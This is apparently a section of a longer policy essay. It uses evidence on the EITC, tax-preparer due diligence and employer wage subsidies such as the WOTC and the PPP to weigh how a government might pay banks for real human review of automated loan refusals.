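*Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (Rothstein, 2010) simulates the credit's effects on wages and incomes. Under Rothstein's preferred assumptions, each dollar the government spends on the credit raises workers' after-tax incomes by only 73 cents, because employers pay less. Wages also fall for workers who are not eligible, because they compete for the same jobs.

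Rothstein did not measure actual wage cuts. The result depends on how readily mothers take jobs, how many more people employers hire as wages fall, and how easily one kind of worker can replace another. It also assumes that wages can fall, which a minimum wage may prevent. In the simplest textbook case, where every worker gets the subsidy, employers capture a share

*S* / (*S* + *D*),

where *S* is the percentage increase in people willing to work when pay rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage increase in hiring when wages fall by 1%. If *D* is 0.3 and *S* is 0.75, employers capture 71%. If *S* is 0.25, a figure that Kleven cites from a review of earlier studies, they capture 45%. If nobody responds to the subsidy, they capture nothing. Anyone who accepts Kleven's view of the employment evidence should therefore expect a much smaller loss to employers than Rothstein found.

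In *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?*, Leigh (2010) found from actual wages that a 10% more generous credit was associated with a 5% fall in the pay of high-school dropouts. That fall is larger than almost any worker's gain from the extra credit, so other differences between states probably explain part of it.

The same calculation applies when a government pays the employer. If *S* is 0.25 and *D* is 0.3 for trained loan officers, employers would keep 45% of a subsidy and 55% would go to the officers as higher pay. Higher pay might attract more officers eventually, but at first the government could spend a lot without getting many more hours of review.

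### What a paid preparer has to do

About half of the people who claim refundable credits such as the EITC pay someone to prepare their tax return. The law requires these preparers to check that their clients qualify, so their work is a fairly direct test of whether a checklist leads people to examine a case.

GAO lists four duties for tax preparers. They must submit Form 8867, a due diligence checklist, with the return; record how they calculated the credit; make reasonable inquiries and document them; and keep the records for three years. The duty to inquire most resembles effective review. For example, if a 22-year-old client says she has sons aged 10 and 11, the preparer has to ask further questions and write down the answers.

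Preparers could once either complete the form or record the same information in another way, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Final Regs on EITC Due Diligence Issued* (2011). The rules issued that year required them to submit the form itself. The IRS tells preparers to check that their software includes the form and has not disabled it. The IRS can see at once when a form is missing and may then send a letter or assess a penalty, but it cannot tell from the form whether anyone asked the client a question.

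The penalty was $545 per failure for returns filed in 2022 and is $650 for those filed in 2026. It applies separately to each benefit the form covers, so one return can lead to four penalties totalling $2,600.

Few preparers pay this penalty. In 2021 about 122,000 preparers each filed at least 25 EITC returns. The year before, the IRS had selected 1,035 preparers for a due diligence visit, in which examiners check 25 to 50 client files. One failure in each of 50 files would have cost a preparer $27,250. But by January 2025 the IRS had collected only 18.85% of the penalties it had assessed on preparers without credentials for tax years 2018 to 2021, Leddy reports in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*. Together, these figures give an expected cost of about $44 a year. For someone who prepares 100 EITC returns, that is 44 cents each, enough to pay for about 20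 seconds of an Alder officer's time. The IRS looks for risky preparers, so a careless one is more likely than average to be visited.

### Completed forms and wrong returns

The Treasury estimated that about 27% of EITC payments in fiscal year 2024, or roughly $16 billion, were improper. A payment is improper if it is for the wrong amount or lacks enough documentation, so the figure is not a measure of fraud. The estimates come from audits of returns filed several years earlier. When a claimant does not answer an auditor's letters, the IRS generally disallows the credit, even though she may have qualified.

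An IRS study of returns for 2006 to 2008 found that most people who claimed too much did not qualify for the credit at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* points out that the study did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. The improper-payment estimates also do not show how many errors a preparer could have found by asking. About a quarter of EITC spending was improper both before and after the IRS began requiring the checklist with every return. This is only weak evidence against the checklist, because the estimates include returns that people prepared themselves and many other things changed.

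Undercover visits are more informative because the testers know the right answer, as an agency does with a seeded case. During the 2025 filing season, the Center for Taxpayer Rights sent testers on 53 visits to preparers without professional credentials, who completed 25 returns. Nine of the 11 returns were wrong for a scenario in which unmarried parents lived together and each claimed one of their two children. All eight returns for a sole proprietor with cash income were wrong.

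Testers received a copy of Form 8867 with only 15 of the 25 returns, though some of the other preparers may have submitted the form without giving them a copy. Preparers routinely failed to ask relevant questions about the household and its income, according to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*. Some asked the right questions but misapplied the law. Yet preparers often refused to complete a return, typically because the tester had no Social Security card for a child. Preparers were therefore stricter about a missing document, which would be visible in the file, than about asking the necessary questions.

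The sample was small and left out accountants and lawyers, so it does not represent all preparers. But GAO had similar results in 2014, when most of the preparers in 19 undercover visits calculated the wrong refund. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) notes that their errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. About 60% of the preparers registered for 2025 had no credential, and a 2014 court ruling stopped the IRS from requiring them to pass a test. A duty to inquire is unlikely to achieve much if the preparer does not understand the answers.

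### What letters and visits changed

The IRS has run randomised trials of letters and visits meant to make tax preparers more careful. Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests* describes trials before the 2013 and 2014 filing seasons with preparers whose clients reported doubtful self-employment income. A preparer counted as improved if the share of such returns that software flagged as risky fell by at least five percentage points. In two later trials run with the IRS, the federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences counted returns with likely errors in credits and other family benefits. *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers* covers letters to preparers, and *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance Through Outreach to Clients of Return Preparers* covers letters to their clients.

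| What the IRS did | Whose returns the trial measured | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote to preparers about self-employment income | Those preparers' clients | 7 to 9 points more preparers improved |
| Visited preparers about self-employment income | Those preparers' clients | 12 to 13 points more preparers improved |
| Wrote to preparers it had not contacted for three years | Those preparers' clients | Likely errors 2.1 points lower |
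| Wrote to preparers it had contacted recently | Those preparers' clients | No clear difference |
| Wrote to some of a preparer's clients | Clients who received a letter | Likely errors 7.3 points lower |
| Wrote to some of a preparer's clients | The preparer's other clients | Likely errors 3.2 points lower |

Visits worked better than letters, but the IRS dropped them from that programme because each cost more than $100, while a letter cost less than $1. It continued a separate programme of due diligence visits to high-risk preparers. Between 84% and 99% of those visits each year from 2017 to 2021 led to a proposed penalty. The IRS treats this as a sign that it picks the right preparers, but because the visits target high-risk preparers, the penalty rate is not a measure of how ordinary preparers behave.

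The IRS also audits some clients of risky preparers. In 2021, 7% of these audits left the client's tax unchanged. GAO reports that client audits returned about $7 per dollar spent that year, compared with $38 for due diligence visits and $150 for warning letters. But education and enforcement together reached fewer than 2% of preparers, and the IRS did not track whether those preparers stayed more careful in later years.

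All the trials counted errors that software flagged as likely, because only an audit can confirm an error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preparers learning what the software flags. Some may also come from clients giving up a credit they were entitled to, a risk GAO raises. The letters to clients made some stop filing altogether. If money saved is the only measure, an eligible family's lost credit will count as a success.

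Nobody has run a trial comparing preparers who must submit the form with preparers who need not, so the form's own effect is unknown. I think preparers without credentials have completed the form far more often than they have made careful inquiries. The threat of a penalty does seem to change some preparers' behaviour, at least for a season. A regulator could cheaply adapt the letters to clients for lending by writing to a random sample of the people Alder refused, listing the facts the bank relied on and asking whether they are true. The van owner would see the stranger's debt in that list, and Alder's officers would know that someone besides the bank might check their work.

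## What employer wage subsidies show about paying firms

A subsidy for human review would pay firms, unlike the Earned Income Tax Credit, which pays workers. The US government has paid firms to hire or keep people since the late 1960s, and economists have studied the effects using surveys, payrolls and tax records. They disagree about how many jobs the subsidies added, but most of their estimates imply that much of the money went to employers for hiring they would have done anyway.

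### How a payment to employers can miss its aim

Suppose a government pays employers $2,400 for each person they hire from a disadvantaged group, and 100 people get jobs this way. If employers would have hired 80 of them without the money, the payments for those 80 are a windfall. The government has spent $240,000 to add 20 jobs, so each added job costs $12,000, or five times the subsidy. In symbols, the cost per added job is

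*g* / *a*,

where *g* is the subsidy and *a* is the share of subsidised hires that would not otherwise have happened. If *a* fell from 20% to 5%, each added job would cost $48,000.

Some of those 20 people may also have displaced other applicants. If employers would otherwise have given five of the jobs to applicants who did not qualify, the economy gains only 15 jobs, at $16,000 each. Katz (1996) points out in *Wage Subsidies for the Disadvantaged* that the displaced applicants may have prospects just as poor as those of the people who qualify.

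A wage subsidy can hurt the person it is meant to help. An employer who learns that an applicant qualifies also learns that she has been on welfare or in prison. If the stigma deters the employer more than the money attracts them, she is less likely to be hired.

An employer can also collect the subsidy by changing when it hires or how it records jobs. It might dismiss workers when their subsidy runs out and replace them with newly subsidised ones, which economists call churning. Or it might give an existing job a new title or move staff to a new company so that they count as new hires. Katz notes that paying only for additional jobs would avoid windfalls, but the government would have to know how many people each firm would have employed without the subsidy.

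### Paying for growth in 1977

The New Jobs Tax Credit, which ran from mid-1977 to the end of 1978, used the previous year's payroll as a stand-in for that unknown number. A firm got back half of the first $4,200 of each worker's wages, but only for growth beyond the first 2%. A firm that grew from 100 workers to 105, each earning at least $4,200, would have received nothing for the first two additional workers and $2,100 for each of the other three, or $6,300 in total.

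A firm that had always planned to grow by 5% received the same $6,300. A shrinking firm that kept two jobs by laying off eight people instead of ten received nothing. The credit was also capped at $100,000 per firm, or about 47 workers, so it gave a large company that already planned to add several hundred no reason to add one more.

Katz reviews two studies of the credit. In a survey of employers, Perloff and Wachter found that firms that knew about it grew over 3% more than similar firms that did not know. But only 34% of firms knew, and growing firms had the most reason to find out. Bishop estimated that the credit added between 150,000 and 670,000 jobs in construction and retail within a year, while the economy was already recovering. The credit probably created some jobs, but that range is too wide to tell whether they were worth the $5.7 billion in lost tax.

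### Targeting particular workers

Congress replaced this credit with the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit, which ran for most of the period from 1979 to 1994. It originally paid half of first-year wages and a quarter of second-year wages, on up to $6,000 a year, for workers in groups such as poor young people, welfare recipients and certain former prisoners. Workers could get a voucher from the public Employment Service to show employers, but according to Katz, the main users of the credit were large retail and service firms that paid outside companies to find eligible workers among their new employees and obtain the vouchers. Because these firms checked eligibility only after hiring, the subsidy is unlikely to have affected whom they chose.

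In 1994 the Labor Department's inspector general concluded that employers would have hired 92% of the subsidised workers anyway. Using a survey of 3,500 employers, Bishop and Montgomery found a larger effect, with each subsidised hire creating between 0.13 and 0.3 new jobs at the firm. This is close to the 20 in 100 in the example above. However, firms that were growing quickly for other reasons may have been more likely to use the credit, so this estimate could be too high.

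Katz found a larger effect by studying Congress's withdrawal of the credit from some workers. From 1989, poor 23- and 24-year-olds no longer qualified, while those aged 18 to 22 still did. Employment among the older group fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to what other young people's employment would have predicted. Katz roughly calculated that 40% to 52% of the subsidised jobs in that age group had been additional. But the fall seems to have begun in 1988, before the rule changed, so something else may have contributed to it. The estimate also counts only the target group's job gains, some of which may have come at other workers' expense.

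In 1980 and 1981, researchers in Dayton, Ohio, tested whether welfare recipients could use a wage subsidy to persuade employers to hire them. They randomly assigned job seekers to three groups. One group received vouchers that employers could exchange for cash, and another received vouchers for a tax credit. The researchers encouraged both groups to give employers leaflets about the offer. The third group also qualified for the tax credit, but nobody gave them vouchers or told them they qualified.

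About 13% of the people with vouchers found work, compared with about 21% of those without. Burtless's *Are Targeted Wage Subsidies Harmful?* (1985) suggests that the vouchers stigmatised their holders and gave employers a way to screen out poor applicants. This explanation is speculative because the trial measured who found work, not what employers thought. But in a second randomised trial, in Wisconsin, people trained to tell employers about their eligibility also did worse than those without the training.

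### How firms claimed the Work Opportunity Tax Credit

When Congress created the Work Opportunity Tax Credit (WOTC) in 1996, it tried to stop firms from checking which workers were eligible only after hiring them. The employer and the worker had to sign a form, under penalty of perjury, stating that by the day of the job offer the worker had supplied the details that made her eligible. The employer had 28 days after hiring her to apply to a state agency. For most groups, the credit was worth 25% of first-year wages if she worked at least 120 hours and 40% if she worked at least 400, with a maximum credit of $2,400. By 2022 it covered about 2.5 million hires a year, roughly 4% of all new hires in the country.

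The largest study of the Work Opportunity Tax Credit's effects, *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies* (Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver, 2026), used Wisconsin records and found no effect on hiring, earnings or how long workers stayed. According to an earlier version, *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, about two-thirds of subsidised workers qualified because their families received food stamps. Congress raised the age limit for this group from 25 to 40 in 2007, so Jain and colleagues compared food-stamp recipients just below 40 with those just above it, who should have had much the same prospects. They also studied what changed when the age limit rose, and when Wisconsin let employers apply online in 2017.

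In all three comparisons, people who qualified for the subsidy were more likely to hold a subsidised job but no more likely to be employed overall. Combining the results, Jain and colleagues estimate that about 97% of subsidised hires would have happened anyway, and they cannot rule out that all of them would have. Firms in Wisconsin received an average of $1,098 for each approved worker. If 2.8% of those hires were additional, each additional hire cost about $39,000. The typical job in the programme paid a worker about $2,600 in total before she left.

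| Programme and estimate | Share of subsidised hires that were additional | Cost per added job, as a multiple of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Jobs credit, Katz (ages 23 and 24) | 40% to 52% | about 2 to 2.5 |
| Targeted Jobs credit, Bishop and Montgomery | 13% to 30% | about 3 to 8 |
| Targeted Jobs credit, inspector general | 8% | 12.5 |
| WOTC, Jain and colleagues | about 3%, possibly none | about 36 or more |

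An older study by Sarah Hamersma compared about 3,500 welfare recipients between 1997 and 2002, some of whom had been on welfare just long enough to qualify. Eligibility raised their employment by 5.9 percentage points in the short run but not in the long run. This comparison is weaker than one between people aged 39 and 40, because people who stay on welfare for nine months may differ from those who leave after seven. Maxwell School's *Does the Work Opportunity Tax Credit Help Workers?* (2026) describes Hamersma's early research as reaching the same result as the new study.

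Letting firms apply online for a hiring credit in Wisconsin increased approved claims by half, from about 8,000 to 12,000 a quarter, but did not increase hiring of eligible workers. Firms only received more money for people they were already hiring.

To find out why, Jain and colleagues drew a random sample of 170 firms that used the credit and applied for their advertised jobs. Only 18% of the applications included a question that would reveal whether an applicant qualified. In nearly half of those, the question appeared on the website of a consultant or payroll company hired by the firm, often with a promise that the employer would not see the answer. If the firm hired the applicant, the outside company used her answer to claim the credit. Jain and colleagues conclude that the people making hiring decisions knew who qualified at no more than 10% of firms using the credit. Wisconsin Watch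 reports that even when a firm collected the answers itself, they might never leave the human resources office.

Firms had reasons for not telling hiring managers who was eligible for the credit. In a 2025 draft of the study, Jain and colleagues describe a survey of people with hiring experience at firms that claimed the credit but did not ask about it beforehand. Of these people, 68% cited fear of discrimination lawsuits, and 38% cited concern about scaring off applicants. The fear of lawsuits is understandable, because a manager who preferred food-stamp recipients under 40 would be favouring younger applicants, and US law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. The federal agency that enforces the law has said that favouring eligible workers is not discrimination, but its opinion does not bind the courts.

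Jain and colleagues found no sign of churning. Jobs did not tend to end just after the worker had earned $6,000, when the credit ran out, and firms did not keep workers just long enough to pass 120 or 400 hours. This is reassuring about the firms' motives, but it may only mean that the managers who decided when to let people go knew as little about the credit as those who hired them. Half of the approved claims in Wisconsin went to 48 firms, which made 9% of all hires. Just over half of the top 50 firms were temporary staffing agencies.

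The credit has lapsed and, according to the IRS, does not apply to anyone who started work after December 31, 2025. On October 30, 2026, more than 470 business organisations asked Congress to renew it retroactively to January 1, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2026). Congress would then be paying for ten months of hiring that employers had already done. Some employers may have hired in the hope of a renewal, since, according to TaxProf Blog, the credit has lapsed at least six times over its thirteen extensions. But few hiring managers considered the credit even when it was in force, so nearly all of the back payments would probably be a windfall.

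### Where firms did respond

Some subsidies have led firms to employ more people. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the French government announced a rebate on payroll contributions for low-paid workers hired in the following year by firms with fewer than ten employees. The rebate cut the cost of employing a minimum-wage worker by about 12%. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019), Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon compared firms just below the size limit with slightly larger ones. By late 2009, employment had grown about 0.8 percentage points faster in the eligible firms, and wages had not changed.

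Cahuc and colleagues then used a model of the labour market to identify which features of the credit had mattered. The credit was unexpected, so firms could not put off hiring until it started. It was also temporary, which gave firms a reason to hire during the recession rather than later. Most of the jobs paid close to the legal minimum, so the money could not go into higher wages. They estimate that a permanent credit for jobs with flexible wages would have cost much more per job.

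The last of these features follows from the simple model of wages used for the Earned Income Tax Credit. In that model, a subsidy equal to 1% of wages raises employment by

*S·D* / (*S* + *D*) percent,

where *S* is again the response of workers to higher pay and *D* is the response of employers to lower labour costs. Katz's best guesses for low-paid Americans are 0.4 for *S* and 0.5 for *D*. A 10% subsidy would then raise employment by about 2.2% and pay by about 5.6%. If pay cannot move and plenty of people are looking for work, employment rises by the full 5%. A subsidy for loan officers, who earn well above the minimum wage, would lack this advantage.

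Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers paid on young workers from about 31% to about 15% of wages, in two steps in 2007 and 2009. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) found in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, while young workers' pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers. Firms that already employed many young people saved the most tax, and they took on more staff, invested more and raised pay for employees of all ages. The effects appeared stronger in firms that had trouble borrowing. A firm short of cash can use even a payment for workers it already has to fund an expansion it could not otherwise afford.

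Sweden's tax cut succeeded but was expensive because it covered every young worker, including those who already had jobs. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz calculated that each added job cost more than four times as much as directly hiring someone at the average wage.

| Programme | What the firm had to do | What the firm knew when hiring | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jobs Tax Credit, 1977 | Calculate its payroll growth and claim on its tax return | Often nothing, since most firms had not heard of it | Probably positive, but very uncertain |
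| WOTC, 1996 to 2025 | Get a form signed for each worker and wait for approval | Managers rarely knew who qualified | None in the largest study |
| French credit, 2009 | Send in a short form for each worker | That nearly any low-paid hire would qualify | Positive |
| Swedish tax cut, 2007 and 2009 | Pay its usual payroll tax at a lower rate | The worker's age | Positive |

In France and Sweden, a manager could tell before hiring whether the subsidy would apply, without asking embarrassing questions. Under WOTC, approval typically came about four months after application in the three states where Jain and colleagues could measure the delay. These differences probably explain part of the contrast, but the programmes also differed in size, economic conditions and the workers they covered. Even a well-designed subsidy can fail if firms have little use for more workers. Jain and colleagues cite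 an Italian subsidy for apprentices that had no effect for this reason.

Governments can also avoid stigma by targeting places instead of people. The US Empowerment Zone credit paid up to $3,000 for each worker who both lived and worked in a distressed area, so an address was enough to show that someone qualified. Glasner and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, report that employment and earnings rose significantly.

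Another approach is to have someone other than the employer find the right worker. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, local agencies helped people look for work and paid half their wages for up to six months while an employer trained them. Employers that repeatedly failed to keep their trainees lost access to the money. In a large randomised trial, among adults for whom the agencies had recommended this kind of training, the programme raised women's earnings by 15% and men's by 10% over 30 months. The trial could not separate the effect of the wage subsidy from that of the help with job hunting.

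### Paying firms to keep people

A subsidy for human review might pay banks to keep reviewers they already have, so programmes that paid firms to retain staff are a closer comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program lent small businesses about $800 billion. The government forgave a loan if the firm spent most of it on payroll and broadly maintained staffing and pay.

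*The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimated that the roughly $510 billion the program lent in 2020 preserved two to three million job-years (one job kept for one year), at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. Only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. Nearly every eligible small business took a loan, including many that had never planned to lay anyone off and could meet the program's condition without changing anything.

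The programme also aimed to keep businesses alive, and Congress wanted the money paid out within weeks, before anyone could work out which firms were in trouble. That is a fair defence of an emergency measure, but a government that wants bank staff to review loan refusals has more time and can find out beforehand which banks already do this.

Congress did try to target the Employee Retention Credit, from the same period, at firms in trouble. It was worth up to $5,000 per employee for 2020 and up to $21,000 for 2021. To qualify, a firm generally had to show that its receipts had fallen sharply or that a government order had fully or partly suspended its business. A fall in receipts is easy to check, but the meaning of "partly suspended" left a lot of room for argument. Promoters who took a share of the refund told firms that almost any disruption would qualify them.

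The IRS stopped processing new claims in September 2023 because so many looked improper. In June 2024 it reported on a review of more than one million claims worth about $86 billion. Between 10% and 20% showed clear signs of error, and another 60% to 70% carried an unacceptable level of risk. The IRS could not safely pay this second group without looking further, though the claims were not necessarily wrong. Payroll records could prove that the employees existed and what they earned, but not that a government order had disrupted the business.

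### Buying headcount and buying review

Most of these programmes paid firms to employ people, and a government can see from payroll records whether someone worked at a firm and for how long. The hard part was working out whether that person would have worked there without the subsidy. A government that subsidised human review would face the same problem, and it would also have no routine record of whether an officer examined a file properly.

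Suppose a government paid 40% of reviewers' wages, the top rate under WOTC. Effective review of Alder Bank's 100,000 refusals takes about 14 officers and costs $2 million a year in wages, so the bank could claim $800,000. But if it already employs 14 people to sell loans, it could claim the subsidy by changing their job title to "reviewer" and having them spend 30 seconds confirming each refusal, about 3% of their working time. An auditor would find 14 salaried reviewers, but the van owner would still be refused.

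Glasner and Ozimek propose a way to prevent sham jobs under a subsidy paid directly to low-wage workers rather than to their employers. An employer would have to pay at least $7.25 an hour before the government added anything, and the government would add at most $7, so inventing a job to collect the subsidy would lose money. The same protection does not work for a payment per recorded review, because a token review costs Alder only 67 cents and any larger payment would make token reviews profitable.

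The experience with WOTC also suggests that it matters who inside the bank knows about the money. The tax department could claim a review credit every year without the manager who sets the officers' quota ever hearing of it. That manager would have a reason to allow 15 minutes a file only if the payment reached the lending department's own budget and depended on what the officers found. Firms in France and Sweden responded when the saving was attached to a decision a manager was already making, but those studies measured jobs and wages, not how well people in the subsidised jobs did their work.

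## Designing a subsidy for human review

A government that wants to subsidize human review at Alder Bank first has to decide what to pay for. It could cover part of the reviewers' wages, or pay per hour of review, per file reviewed or per error caught. It could also fund training or a pool of reviewers that small lenders share. This choice matters more than the amount, because several of these payments would reward 30-second reviews as much as careful ones.

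### What the government could count

Wages are the easiest to check because payroll records already show them. But Alder could relabel loan sellers as reviewers and claim for their wages, and even if its claims were honest, it would still have a reason to rush reviews. Effective review costs the bank $28.93 more per file than token review, including $9.60 lost by lending to people whom the software had correctly refused. A subsidy of 40% of officers' wages would reduce the difference to $21.20. Even if the government paid all of their wages, Alder would still lose $9.60 per file by reviewing properly, unless the bank made at least $500 on each good borrower whom the software refused and its officers approved.

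An hourly payment depends on time spent on files instead of on a job title. But the bank keeps the time records, and the review times it reports would probably cluster at whatever length earned the most, as self-employed people's reported incomes do under the Earned Income Tax Credit. With a payment per file, if each token review earns a profit, Alder also gains from every additional refusal and has a reason to advertise to people it expects to turn down.

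Training helps only if reviewers then have the time and authority to use it. Paying for each real error that officers correct is closer to what the public wants. Alder would prefer effective review if the payment were above $1,507 per correction, and the total subsidy would fall automatically as the software improved. But the bank would report its own corrections, and it could set the software's cut-off too high, have officers reverse the extra refusals and claim for each one. It would also have less reason to buy better software, because if officers caught half the errors, each additional mistake by the software would earn the bank about $750 on average.

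The government can avoid these problems by paying for the catch rate in seeded cases, as the agency does in the specimen contract clause. That payment doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong or on how Alder classifies its own decisions.

Small lenders also face fixed costs. A lender with 1,000 refusals a year needs about 250 hours of careful review, or a seventh of one officer's time. Testing its reviewer with 400 seeded cases, at $80 each, would cost $32,000, or $32 per refusal. Seven such lenders could share one full-time reviewer and cut the cost of testing to about $4.60 per refusal. Because she would work for the pool, no lender's manager would set her quota. But she would need the authority to reverse refusals, which lenders may resist because they would bear the losses from her mistakes.

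| Payment for | Windfall | Relabelling | Does token review earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Existing reviewers qualify | Other staff become "reviewers" | Yes |
| Hours | Existing review time qualifies | The bank pads its time logs | Yes, if the logs are false |
| Files | Files the bank already reviews qualify | Every refusal becomes "reviewed" | Yes |
| Real errors corrected | Existing corrections qualify | Ordinary approvals become "corrections" | Very little |
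| Catch rate in seeded cases | Banks that already review well collect in full | Difficult unless the bank can spot the test files | Very little |
| Training | Courses the bank already runs qualify | Ordinary work becomes "training" | Yes |
| Shared pool | Small if members have no reviewer now | Lenders move existing staff into the pool | Yes, if the pool earns a flat fee per file |

### What it takes to close the gap

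With a flat payment of $20 a file, as in the earlier example, Alder makes $19.33 on a token review and loses $9.60 on an effective one. The difference is still $28.93, because both kinds of review earn the same payment. Raising the payment to $40 would make effective review profitable, but token review would remain more profitable by the same amount.

A payment for the catch rate treats the two differently. Effective review catches 50% of errors and token review catches 2%, so the payment for each percentage point has to be at least

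$28.93 / (50 − 2) ≈ $0.6027 per file.

| Per file | Token review | Effective review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Alder | $0.67 | $29.60 |
| Profit with a flat $20 | $19.33 | −$9.60 |
| Payment at 60.27 cents per point | $1.21 | $30.14 |
| Profit with that payment | $0.54 | $0.54 |

At this rate Alder would be indifferent, so the government would have to pay slightly more, perhaps 61 cents. Over 100,000 refusals, the subsidy would cost about $3 million a year.

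Effective review has a net value of $7.04 million a year, after counting the officers' time and the wrong reversals. The $3 million subsidy only moves those costs from the bank to taxpayers, so subtracting it would count them twice. Raising the money has a further cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Assuming each dollar of tax does 30 cents of harm in this way, the subsidy costs society about $0.9 million a year. Society would still be about $6.1 million a year better off than with no review, and $5.8 million better off than with token review.

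That calculation assumes that Alder would otherwise have chosen token review. A bank that already reviewed its files properly would collect the same $3 million and change nothing. On these figures, the subsidy does more good than harm if at least 14% of recipient banks of Alder's size would otherwise have chosen token review. The largest study of the Work Opportunity Tax Credit suggests that only about 3% of subsidised hires happened because of the credit, so a government shouldn't assume that even 14% of banks would change their behaviour.

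Paying only for improvement on last year's catch rate might reduce the windfall, but a careful bank would then get nothing, while a bank that let its reviews deteriorate for a year could earn money by restoring them. Asking banks to bid for the subsidy would lower the price, but the lowest bids would tend to come from banks that planned to review their files anyway.

A payment of about 60 cents per point would give Alder $1,507 for each error corrected. Alder would still want its officers to be too cautious about overturning refusals, as it would under liability of that size. Paying $2 per point, the full value of the harm prevented, would correct this and cost $10 million a year. The bank would not approve everyone to raise its catch rate, because it would bear the losses. If someone else bore them, as the agency did under the public contract, the government would have to deduct money for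 false reversals.

The subsidy also has to change with the software's error rate. At 0.4%, the same payment would still buy effective review of every refusal, but that review would do about $2 million more harm than good. Limiting the subsidy to the 10,000 riskiest files would cost about $300,000 a year and buy review worth about $453,000.

### What recent proposals would pay for

None of the prominent American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would pay for human review. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* examines six federal bills from the year ending in March 2026 and finds that they mainly aim to collect better data on AI's effects on jobs and to support training.

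One of the six, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give employers a tax credit for 30% of the cost of teaching workers to use, manage and build AI systems. The limit would be $2,500 per employee each year, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), published by Gottheimer's office. If Alder claimed the maximum for all 14 officers, it would receive $35,000, or about 1% of what it saves by using token review. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce Training Act* notes that the credit would also cover wages during training, which would give firms a reason to record ordinary work as training.

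Representative Sam Liccardo's SKILL Act would pay employers that support college training programmes $2,500 for each student who finishes and another $2,500 if they hire the graduate. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) reports that the bill would provide $500 million a year in credits. That would cover 100,000 people if employers hired every student. The bill could help Alder find staff, but it would not affect how long those staff spent on a file.

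Other proposals would pay firms to keep workers or move them to new jobs. Traders Union's *U.S. tech giants face calls to share AI gains with workers* summarises a *Financial Times* commentary that proposes a "redeployment tax credit". AI Directory attributes the commentary to Gene Sperling, founder of the Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University. The credit would cover up to 75% of apprenticeship or training costs for new jobs and up to 50% of first-year wages, and the government could recover the money from employers that broke their commitments to workers. If Alder moved 14 loan sellers into reviewer jobs, it could receive up to $1 million towards their first-year wages whether or not they examined the files.

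To limit windfalls, Sperling would have three federal departments judge competing applications and give priority to employers that apply jointly with their workers. Workers may know whether a firm really plans to cut their jobs, so involving them could help. But officials would still have to guess what each firm would have done without the credit.

Sen. Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would fund grants for retaining and redeploying workers. Employers would have to consult workers, report results and return misused money. The grants would cover people whose jobs the employer expects AI to affect materially, so Alder could include all its loan officers based on its own forecast. The bill's performance measures include retention, earnings and job quality, but not the accuracy of workers' decisions.

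The AI developer Anthropic (2026) lists multi-year tax credits for keeping and redeploying workers among its policy options. It warns that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and would have to be designed to deal with noncompliance and fraud.

A third group of proposals would tax AI and spend the money on jobs elsewhere. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies on either their revenue from AI or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever produced the higher tax. (Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes.) A new federal agency would use the money to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. Casar's office argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would also save jobs by helping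 to offset a tax break for automation.

The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Even if Alder spent $1 on AI for each file and its supplier passed on the whole 3% tax, the bank would pay only 3 cents more per file. That would have almost no effect on its choice when careful review costs $28.93 more. A conventional scoring model might not use tokens at all.

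Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington research institute, sorts the wider range of proposals into four groups:

- "brakes" that slow automation;
- "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose;
- "buffers" that protect people who lose income;
- "shifts" that change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates.

It counts state laws requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions as brakes, but notes that relatively few people have ever made such decisions. A law that protects those judgments may therefore save few jobs, and a subsidy large enough to protect employment across the economy could fail to improve the judgments.

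### Whether the tax code already favours software

Supporters of these measures often argue that the tax code encourages firms to replace people. If it does, a subsidy for reviewers might partly correct an existing bias instead of creating a new one.

The best-known estimates, from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), put the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. They put the rate on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of that decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of their investments sooner.

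This could cause too much automation. Suppose tax takes a quarter of an officer's pay. Alder pays $80 for an hour of her work, and she keeps $60, the least she would accept. Untaxed software could do the same work for $75. The bank saves $5 by switching, but the government loses $20 in tax and the officer is no better off, so society loses $15. Automation that saves a firm very little can therefore do harm overall, but software that did the job for $10 would still be worth having.

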